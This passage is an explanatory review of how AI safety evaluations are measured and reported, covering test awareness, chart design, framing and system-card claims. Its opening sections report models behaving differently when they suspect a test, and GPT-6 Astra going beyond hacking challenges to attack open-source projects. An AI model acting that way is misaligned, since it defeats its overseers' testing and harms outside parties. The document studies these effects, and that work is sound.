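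The gap of 21.9 points between the last two is the paper's headline result, but the sentence about refusing is close to a hint to refuse, as Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge. Less leading sentences about safety, such as one about the model's "boundaries", raised refusals by only 2 or 3 points over the unspecific sentence. The experiment also lacked a control in which the inserted sentence was unrelated to testing. The results are therefore good evidence that the kind of suspicion affects how often Qwen refuses, but weaker evidence of how much effect suspicion itself has.

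Zhuang and Aranguri could not reproduce Aranguri and Bloom's method on Qwen. They cut the reasoning off just before the suspicious sentence and let Qwen continue, but in about two thirds of cases it soon expressed the same kind of suspicion again. Qwen's suspicion seems to come from the request and the earlier reasoning, so removing one sentence doesn't create a run without suspicion to compare with.

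### Cues in the prompt

Nayan and colleagues added cues to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared the answers of 35 models, rather than sorting runs by what the model wrote. These are retests under new conditions, but two graders also scored the answers. The table gives the average share of requests that the models complied with.

| Cue added to the request | Grader model | Keyword rule |
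|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the answer | 13.2% | 17.4% |

The grader model rated models as safer when they were told that a grader would assess them, and the effect was slightly larger when they were told that the situation was real. The first result fits the idea that suspicion of a test inflates safety scores. But perhaps the models take both cues as signs that their answer matters, and respond to that rather than to the idea of a test.

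The keyword rule barely detects either effect. Across four cues and 35 models, the grader model found 21 significant effects in 140 comparisons, while the keyword rule found one. An evaluator using keywords could have concluded that these models don't react to test cues.

A third kind of cue had the opposite effect on some models. When Nayan and colleagues described the situation as hypothetical, Qwen2-7B's compliance rate rose by 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused 16.5% of tasks described as real and 10.7% of the same tasks described as hypothetical. The lost refusals became unclear answers, so its compliance hardly changed. Its reasoning mentioned evaluation more often in the hypothetical version (3.9% of runs against 1.7%), so refusals fell as suspicion rose, whereas both rose in Zhuang and Aranguri's data. But these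 mentions are too rare to explain the drop in refusals.

These studies disagree about how much suspicion matters and in which direction, partly because they measure different things. Aranguri and Bloom found that the suspicious sentence caused a shift, and Zhuang and Aranguri found that the size of the shift depends on which kind of test the model suspects. Apollo found no consistent relationship in GPT-5, while Nayan and colleagues found effects that vary with the cue, the model and the grader. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction from one model, such as "subtract 10 points for suspicion", to another.

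### The split for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one result both with and without the runs in which the model suspected a test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replaced only the final turn of every conversation, with another AI model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

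| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Runs with voiced suspicion | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags overall. Voiced suspicion of a test more than tripled, but the improvement didn't depend on it. On tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags.

The counts alone nearly establish this. Even if every severe flag had come from an unsuspecting run, the rates among those runs would have been 0.139% for Sol and 0.069% for Astra, still a 50% fall. In the invented example, the shift could hide a worse model because the new model suspected a test in 80% of its runs, compared with fewer than 10% of runs here. The small number of flags creates more uncertainty. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from about 30% to 69%,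 so the difference between 53% and 57% means little.

The split accounts only for suspicion that the models wrote down. OpenAI also showed a judge model pairs of simulated and original runs and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this more informative about evaluation awareness than the rate of suspicious remarks. Both the pooled and the split figures also depend on a monitor that judged behaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

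Suspicion was much more common in Apollo's tests of Astra, which the same system card summarises. Astra voiced it in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge, for example by attacking open-source software projects. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it did this only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 12% overstates the danger, and dropping the suspicious runs would lower the failure rate instead of raising it.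 But the institute points out that, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A failure in a suspicious run may therefore still predict a failure outside a test.

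## What readers take from charts and wording

After an evaluator decides which runs to count, how to grade them and what to divide by, most readers see only a chart and a few sentences. Experiments show that chart design and wording can each change what people conclude from identical numbers. Participants judged things such as sales figures, medical treatments and an invented game, but not AI evaluations, so applying the results to AI safety reports is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for charts, because a bar chart of unsafe rates looks like any other bar chart, but less safe for wording, because readers may already have firm opinions about the company that wrote the report.

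### The same bars in four arrangements

Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*, tested whether the position of the bars affects which comparisons people make. Each chart showed six values, such as the sales of two ice cream flavours in three markets. The researchers drew two sets of values in four ways:

- **Overlaid**: one axis, with the two flavours' bars next to each other in each market.
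- **Adjacent**: a separate panel for each flavour, side by side.
- **Vertical**: the same two panels, one above the other.
- **Stacked**: one column per market, with one flavour on top of the other.

Seventy-four online participants saw all eight charts and wrote down their two main takeaways from each. They also marked on the chart what they had compared, because sentences alone were too ambiguous in pilot tests. For example, "East makes more revenue from Company A and B" could be about the two companies' total or about each company separately. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into 12 types of comparison, agreeing on 89.5% of the answers, and counted 1,100 comparisons in total.

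People tend to see things that are close together as a group, and they find it easier to compare things that line up. Xiong and colleagues expected both tendencies to affect how viewers read the charts. In an overlaid chart, the two bars for each market form a pair, so a viewer can easily compare one pair with the others. In an adjacent chart, the three bars for one flavour form a group, and the viewer is more likely to compare markets within that flavour.

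The results mostly fit this pattern:

| Arrangement | More common than expected | Less common than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaid | One market against the others, both flavours together; one bar against all the rest | One market against the others, within one flavour |
| Adjacent | One market against the others, within one flavour | One market against the others, both flavours together |
| Vertical | One market against one other, within one flavour | One bar against all the rest |
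| Stacked | Nothing in particular | One bar against several others |

The arrangement had a modest effect on the type of comparison, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.2. Comparisons of the two flavours in a single market (28% of all comparisons) and of their overall sales (13%) were among the most common, and the researchers found no sign that either depended on the arrangement.

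Professional designers were not very good at predicting these effects. Xiong and colleagues asked 45 volunteers from the software companies Adobe and Tableau which arrangement would best prompt each of five comparisons. The designers correctly chose the overlaid chart for spotting the highest or lowest single bar, and correctly had no favourite for comparing the flavours overall. But they chose the stacked chart for comparing markets across both flavours, when the overlaid chart worked best. For comparing two markets within a flavour, they chose the overlaid chart, when the vertical one worked best. They also had a clear favourite for comparing the two flavours in one market, where the arrangement made no difference.

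A small invented example shows how this could affect a safety report. Models K and L have the following unsafe rates on three kinds of harm, and an evaluator can put the six bars in either order:

| Order | Bar 1 | Bar 2 | Bar 3 | Bar 4 | Bar 5 | Bar 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By model | K fraud 8% | K harassment 4% | K hacking 10% | L fraud 14% | L harassment 3% | L hacking 6% |
| By harm | K fraud 8% | L fraud 14% | K harassment 4% | L harassment 3% | K hacking 10% | L hacking 6% |

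When results are ordered by model, much as in the adjacent chart, readers are more likely to notice that Model K fails most often on hacking and Model L on fraud, so the models seem to have different weaknesses. When results are ordered by harm, as in the overlaid chart, readers are more likely to notice that fraud is the worst problem across both models and that Model L has the tallest bar. Model L then looks more dangerous, although it has the lower rate on two of the three harms and the models' averages are almost equal (7.3% for K and 7.7% for L).

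Many evaluators would order the results by harm so that readers compare the models on each harm. The experiment gives little reason to expect this to work, since people made that comparison about equally often in every arrangement. Xiong and colleagues suggest stating the intended comparison in the caption, and an evaluator who wants readers to know that Model L is safer on hacking should probably say so.

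The study covered only simple bar charts, and it recorded which comparisons people made, not whether they made them accurately.

### Error bars

Error bars on a chart can show either uncertainty about an average or the spread of individual outcomes. A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of it, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side and covers about 95% of individual outcomes. With 1,000 observations, the prediction interval is about 32 times as wide. Collecting more data shrinks the confidence interval but not the prediction interval, because it doesn't reduce the variation among individual outcomes.

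Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked 2,351 Americans to imagine competing in a game where the player who slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Slides varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both boulders, so a player with the special boulder would beat one with the standard boulder only 57% of the time.

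Half the participants saw the averages with confidence intervals, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. These intervals extended less than a metre either side, so the two boulders looked clearly different. The other half saw prediction intervals, which extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. When the caption described only the interval in the chart, the average answers were:

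| Question | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price worth paying for it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The last figure assumes that a player wants only to maximise expected winnings. The special boulder raises the chance of winning 250 from 50% to 57%, which adds 7% of 250, or 17.5, to expected winnings.

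Both groups overestimated the special boulder, but those who saw confidence intervals overestimated it much more. The groups differed by 1.29 standard deviations on the chance of winning, which is very large for an experiment of this kind, and by 0.57 on the price. Hofman and colleagues left out the roughly one in four participants who didn't give 50% as the chance of winning with the standard boulder, but including them gave similar results.

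Other participants saw the same charts with captions that described both kinds of interval. The captions reduced the charts' effect but didn't eliminate it. The gap in the estimated chance of winning fell to 0.40 standard deviations, and the gap in price fell from 30 to 18 dollars.

A second experiment, which analyzed 1,830 participants, added a much better boulder that would win 76% of the time. On average, people who saw prediction intervals rated this boulder's chance of winning 10 percentage points higher than the weaker one's. The difference was only 3 points among people who saw confidence intervals, partly because many of them had already put the weaker boulder's chance close to 100%.

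An evaluator could easily cause the same misunderstanding. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 answers from each of two models for harmfulness, and the averages and spread match those of the two boulders. A chart with confidence intervals would show a clear gap, and many readers would conclude that one model nearly always gives the less harmful answer, even though it does so only 57% of the time.

The confidence interval can still be the right choice for some readers. Hofman and colleagues picked questions that matter to someone facing a single outcome, and they point out that policymakers may care more about the average over a large group. If a model will answer millions of requests, a small difference in average harm can matter a great deal, and the confidence interval shows whether that difference is real.

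A prediction interval adds little when each answer is either safe or unsafe, because the rate already describes how individual answers vary. Readers can still mistake a clear gap between two models' confidence intervals for a large difference in their individual answers. If the models have unsafe rates of 2% and 4%, the intervals may be clearly separated on the chart even though both models answer at least 94% of the same requests safely.

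#### Do experts make the same mistake?

Hofman and colleagues tested only laypeople but suspected that researchers would do no better. Zhang, Heck and colleagues confirmed this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023). In three preregistered experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the average significantly overestimated the effects of treatments. Showing both made their answers more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the findings. Technical training is therefore unlikely to protect readers of AI evaluations, many of whom are data scientists, from the same mistake.

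Experts are also used to seeing the more misleading chart. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, a review of published research papers, found that 85.6% of them contained at least one bar graph. Most of these papers (77.6%) used error bars of one standard error, and only 15.3% used the standard deviation. A bar of one standard error is about half as long as a 95% confidence interval, so it could exaggerate differences even more than the charts in the boulder experiments.

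Putting error bars on solid bars may also cause *within-the-bar bias*, where people tend to judge values inside the bar as more likely than values equally far beyond its end. Hofman and colleagues drew dots instead of bars to avoid this. On a chart of unsafe rates, this bias would reassure readers. If a bar ends at 10% with an error bar from 5% to 15%, readers may think a true rate of 7% is more likely than 13%.

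The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends plotting individual points instead of averages where possible, because readers shown an average will remember it and ignore the uncertainty. This is plausible, but the textbook offers no experiment to support it, and the available evidence suggests that leaving out averages helps only a little. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without the averages marked, and found that marking them biased people's estimates and decisions only slightly.

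Understanding a chart better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*, Frans, Hummelen and colleagues (2023) gave 230 clinicians test results in five formats. The clinicians judged uncertainty most accurately with quantile dot plots, which show a range of possible values as a set of equally likely dots. But the researchers found no direct link between the format and the quality of the clinicians' decisions. Many clinicians preferred ordinary error bars because they were used to them, and their comments revealed several misconceptions about what the bars meant.

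### Shortened and logarithmic axes

Part of the boulder effect came from the scale of the chart. The chart with confidence intervals had a vertical axis from 99 to 105 metres, so a 4-metre difference filled two thirds of it. In the second experiment, Hofman and colleagues also drew the same intervals on an axis from 70 to 130 metres, where the difference filled one fifteenth. The average price people would pay for the weaker special boulder fell from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, which halved the gap with people who saw prediction intervals and would pay 52. The wider range had much less effect on people's estimates of their chance of winning, which stayed far too high.

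Bar charts with shortened axes, which don't start at zero, have a similar effect. In 2021, the psychologist Brenda Yang and her colleagues published five studies in which people judged differences in bar charts. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was shortened. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it to them, and people who were better at reading graphs were just as prone to it.

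The same safety scores can look close or far apart even when a chart follows the usual advice to start the axis at zero. Suppose one model answers 98% of requests safely and another 96%. On an axis from 95% to 100%, the safer model's bar is three times as tall as the other, while on an axis from zero the bars look almost the same. But if the evaluator plots unsafe answers, the rates are 2% and 4%, and the less safe model's bar is twice as tall on an axis that starts at zero. A developer who wanted to play down the difference could follow the advice and choose to plot safe answers.

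Readers can also misread a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the death toll on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The scale also affected people's attitudes and the policies they preferred. But a Canadian experiment in the same year found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement measures, so the evidence for an effect on understanding looks stronger than the evidence for an effect on policy views.

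Logarithmic axes are useful for showing AI models' failure rates, which can range from a few in a million to a few in ten. But a fall from 10% to 1% looks the same on such an axis as a fall from 1% to 0.1%, even though over 1,000 requests the first prevents 90 failures and the second prevents 9.

### Readers who draw their own charts

A better chart may not help when readers already disagree about what the data are for. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied how Americans used charts to argue about the pandemic. They collected almost 500,000 tweets that mentioned charts, maps or dashboards, with more than 41,000 images, and from March to September 2020 they followed five Facebook groups that opposed mask rules.

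These groups often worked from the same official data sets as the health authorities but concluded that the crisis was over and the government's response excessive. Members questioned how officials had collected the figures, pointed out the limits of particular models, and discussed how a different calculation or choice of colours would change what a chart appeared to show. Many of their charts looked as professional as those in newspapers and scientific papers. They also campaigned for governments to release more data.

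Lee and colleagues conclude that clearer charts, more downloadable data and better education in reading graphs might not have changed these people's minds. That goes against the usual assumption that people misread charts because they lack skill.

This study was observational, so it can't show that the charts persuaded anyone. People may have joined the groups because they already opposed the rules, and then looked for data to support their view. The dispute was also partly about values. Many protesters argued that a disease affecting a few people shouldn't restrict the freedom of the majority, and no chart of infections can show whether that is right. Similarly, two people who agree that an AI model gives dangerous help in 1 of 1,000 attempts can still disagree about whether its benefits justify that.

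Including a chart may not in itself make a report more convincing. A 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked when a trivial graph was added to a text about it. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* describes an attempt to replicate this result in a series of experiments with 623 participants. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart did seem to help people understand the information, though probably only a little. The experiments on bars, intervals and axes are better evidence of how charts mislead.

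### One number in different words

In the best-known experiment on wording, published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was about to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people would die, and with the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

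Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. The effect has replicated well but is probably smaller than it first appeared. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction but roughly half as large.

Reading a safety score is more like rating a labelled product than choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People preferred the beef labelled lean, although the labels mean the same thing. "Model B handles 80% of severe requests safely" and "Model B fails on one severe request in five" differ in the same way. The label had less effect when people tasted the beef. This is a guess, but reading a sample of a model's answers might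 also weaken the influence of a flattering score.

Writers also choose whether to describe a change as a ratio or as a difference. Marcus's "four times more likely", for example, describes a gain of 12 percentage points. Medical researchers have run many experiments on this choice, usually by telling people either that a drug halves a risk or that it cuts the risk from, say, 2% to 1%. In 2011, Elie Akl and colleagues pooled these experiments in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. People understood the two formats about equally well but found the relative one more persuasive, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Readers who see only "four times" will therefore probably be more worried than readers who see only "12 percentage points".

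Percentages and head counts can also lead to different decisions. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. Of those who saw the risk as a percentage, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those who saw it as a number out of 100 similar patients. A likely explanation is that the head count made them picture the patients who would go on to hurt someone.

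In the same way, the 157,308 breaks in Gray Swan's contest probably sound more alarming to most readers than a break rate of 2.8%.

### Slanted titles and favourable abstracts

A title can change what readers see in a chart, even when the numbers stay the same. In 2018, Ha-Kyung Kong, Zhicheng Liu and Karrie Karahalios gave people charts on controversial political topics with titles slanted towards one side or the other. People who saw the same chart under different titles took opposing main messages from it, and many still believed the chart was neutral. But the titles had no significant effect on people's attitudes to the topic. A slanted title on a safety chart might therefore change what readers remember about a model without changing their minds about whether AI is dangerous.

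Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in the abstracts of clinical trials, which are often the only part that busy doctors read. They use the word *spin* for wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* looked at 93 reports on heart trials that found no significant effect on their main outcome, and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. Some of these abstracts emphasized a significant secondary outcome and others a subgroup, and the invented campaigner's summary of Active Site's trial did both.

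Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured how spin affects readers. They selected published cancer trials that had found no significant effect on the main outcome but whose abstracts put a favourable spin on the treatment, then rewrote the abstracts without the spin. They randomly assigned one abstract each to 300 clinicians who had written trial reports, served as trial investigators or reviewed research grants. Half received an original abstract with spin, and the rest a rewritten one.

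On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment as 0.71 points more beneficial than those who read one without it (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the interval only just excludes zero. Although they rated the treatment higher, these clinicians also rated the trial as 0.59 points less rigorous, so some may have noticed that the conclusion went too far.

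Spin seems to have a much larger effect on people without medical training. Boutron, in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), tested news stories about drug studies on patients and caregivers:

| Type of study in the news story | Rated benefit with spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-clinical research | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
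| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. The comparison with the clinicians isn't exact, because the patients read news stories and the clinicians read abstracts, but it suggests that journalists and the public are more at risk from a favourable summary of an AI evaluation than specialists are.

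#### A trial in which spin had little effect

A Japanese trial found that an overstated conclusion in an abstract had almost no effect on doctors' judgement of a treatment. It randomly assigned 567 primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without the overstatement, and their ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by 0.07 points (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42). The physicians also rated the overstated conclusions as less valid, by 0.97 points, which indicates that many of them had noticed the problem.

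The Japanese researchers made sure that every abstract clearly reported the results for the main outcome, adding them where necessary, so readers could check the conclusion against the numbers. This may explain why the overstatement had so little effect. However, the confidence intervals of the Japanese trial and the 2014 cancer trial overlap, so their results may not differ by much. If this explanation is right, an AI developer's optimistic conclusion does less harm when the main result appears next to it than when readers have to look for that result in an appendix.

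Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, looked at the 286 physicians in the Japanese trial who had read an overstated conclusion. Only 56% judged it properly, which meant rating its validity below 5 out of 10. The figure was 67% among physicians who had led clinical research and 49% among the rest. The odds of a proper judgement fell by about a third for every ten years in practice.

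Research experience seems to make people harsher as well as more perceptive. Physicians who had led research were less likely than other physicians to accept an accurate conclusion as valid. So when a specialist distrusts an AI developer's summary, the summary may be overstated, or the specialist may distrust summaries in general. Tsujimoto and colleagues warn that their analysis was exploratory and that the physicians who chose to take part were probably keener readers of research than most.

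#### Words for uncertainty

Writers often soften the verb or add a caution to avoid overstating a result. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* describes a randomised trial of such wording in summaries of research on a drug. Some participants read that the research had shown an effect. Others read that there were indications of an effect, with or without a remark that more research was needed. The wording made no significant difference to how effective people thought the drug was (P = 0.25). Varying the type of uncertainty made no significant difference either.

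Listing more sources of uncertainty had a small effect. When the summary gave three sources, 47% of readers considered the drug possibly beneficial, compared with 56% when it gave two. The overall test for this comparison was barely significant (P = 0.048), and it was one of three tests, so the result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

Different people also take words such as "likely" and "probably" to mean different probabilities. *Embracing Uncertainty*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes this problem and advises doctors to give numbers instead. When OpenAI described GPT-4's effect as "at most a mild uplift", one reader could have taken "mild" to mean negligible and another to mean a real but limited danger. An evaluator who changes "shows" to "suggests" makes the sentence more accurate, but can't count on readers to notice the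 difference.

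## Safety claims in developers' system cards

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each major model, reporting its safety tests and the conclusions they draw from them. In 2025, developers often published a model's scores without saying what score would have counted as dangerous, so readers could not check the conclusion even if they accepted every score. Many readers look only for the conclusion, such as "below the High threshold", which sounds like the result of a measurement.

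### Below what?

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, to set "thresholds we can measure" for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. No test score corresponds exactly to that ability, so OpenAI has to decide which scores would indicate it.

OpenAI's system card for its o3 model, released in April 2025, reported four biology tests. OpenAI said one was nearly saturated, meaning that scores were becoming too high to distinguish strong models. On the other three, o3 scored near or above human experts. OpenAI rated o3 below High, but wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". It didn't say what result would have led it to rate o3 High.

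One reader could conclude that OpenAI hadn't ruled out the danger, since a novice with o3 could get expert-level answers. Another could agree with the rating, because answering questions about laboratory work doesn't show that a model can help a novice complete it. Active Site's trial later gave some support to the second reading, but OpenAI hadn't made that argument for o3, so readers had to guess at its reasoning.

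The choice of human baseline can also determine a model's label. On a virology test that OpenAI uses, experts averaged 22%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored about 31%. A model that scored 27% would outperform the average expert but fall below a threshold set at the 80th percentile.

In 2025, Google DeepMind justified its rating of Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of building a weapon. This reason is vague, because it would also fit a model that helped most people through most stages. Google DeepMind also reported results from six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores.

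In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the company's thresholds of concern for biological weapons, so the model didn't need the stronger safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, released the same day. But it had put Opus 4 under those safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger, so the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

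For one test, Anthropic did explain its threshold. Graders scored plans that people wrote for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic estimated that a fivefold uplift would add significant risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. But five times 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached that level. If the people without a model had averaged 12%, Opus 4's 63% would have been more than a fivefold uplift.

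Anthropic's results on hacking were hard to interpret because there were so few. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges ("1/1 easy, 1/3 medium"), while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none. Anthropic reasoned that a model probably needs to solve such challenges consistently before it can meaningfully help with real attacks. Two out of four isn't consistent, so the result fits Anthropic's conclusion. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar challenges runs from 7% to 93%, and Anthropic didn't say what rate would count as consistent. On three larger simulated networks, it said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

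A low score also shows little if the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities. Scores can depend heavily on how testers count attempts, as Google DeepMind's recalculated RE-Bench score showed, and on the tools and prompts they use. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests and tried harder to bring out the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its original scores were poor evidence for that conclusion.

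### One label for mixed results

Even with a stated threshold, a risk label still reduces many results to one word. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, using thresholds it had registered in advance. The model's written political messages were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put text just over the medium threshold. GPT-4o was less persuasive than people in voice, which OpenAI rated low.

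OpenAI gave the persuasion category the higher of its text and voice ratings. It then gave the whole model the rating of its worst category, so GPT-4o was "medium" risk overall, although it was low on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. This rule makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it describes the model badly. The overall rating doesn't show that the text result barely qualified as "medium", or that the voice result, the relevant one for persuasive phone calls, was reassuring.

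A worst-case label also depends on which categories the developer tracks. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above low risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in the 2025 version of its framework. If it had done so a year earlier, GPT-4o would have been rated low risk overall on the same results.

### Results before and after safeguards

A reader also needs to know whether a score describes the model itself or the product that users get. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also add safety classifiers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish results from before and after adding these safeguards.

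Tests run before developers add safeguards show how much harm someone could do by getting around the safeguards, for example by stealing the model and retraining it. Tests run afterward show how easily a user of the released product can get dangerous help. A low score on these later tests could mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer or that it has the knowledge but refuses. If it refuses, someone who later finds a way past the refusals could get the dangerous help.

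Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they instead tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
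| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

OpenAI's o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if you read only the first column, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if you read only the second. Together, the columns suggest that o1 was reasonably safe as long as OpenAI controlled access to it, but that a thief who removed its safeguards would have a model more knowledgeable than Gemini.

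Bowen and colleagues set their danger thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and called both arbitrary. With an accuracy threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been in the same group as o1.

A model's evaluation results can differ greatly depending on the level of access tested. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra completed requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a software flaw. The rate was 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved organisations more access for defensive work. A reader who saw only the 2.4% figure might think Astra could hardly write an exploit, while one who saw only the 92% figure might think any user could get one.

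Testing only the finished product can also miss the failure of one safeguard when another compensates for it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One set of requests asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. With all its safeguards on, the model refused every request. But when OpenAI turned off the classifiers, an early version rarely refused, so nearly all the refusals had depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request without them. The results with all safeguards on were the same throughout, so they would not have revealed the problem.

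Anthropic now releases the same model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. A low score for Fable on a hacking test may therefore be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do, and a high score for Mythos doesn't show what the public can get from it.

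### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and hadn't caused a catastrophe.

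*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence for each skill separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos was far ahead of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic found that Mythos could often get a target to run an attacker's code, which earlier models rarely managed.

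ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks, has 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it tests. Epoch therefore counted success on 65% of the flaws, or about 584, as a perfect score, which raises every model's score by roughly half. Epoch found that the index hardly changed with any cut-off from 50% upwards.

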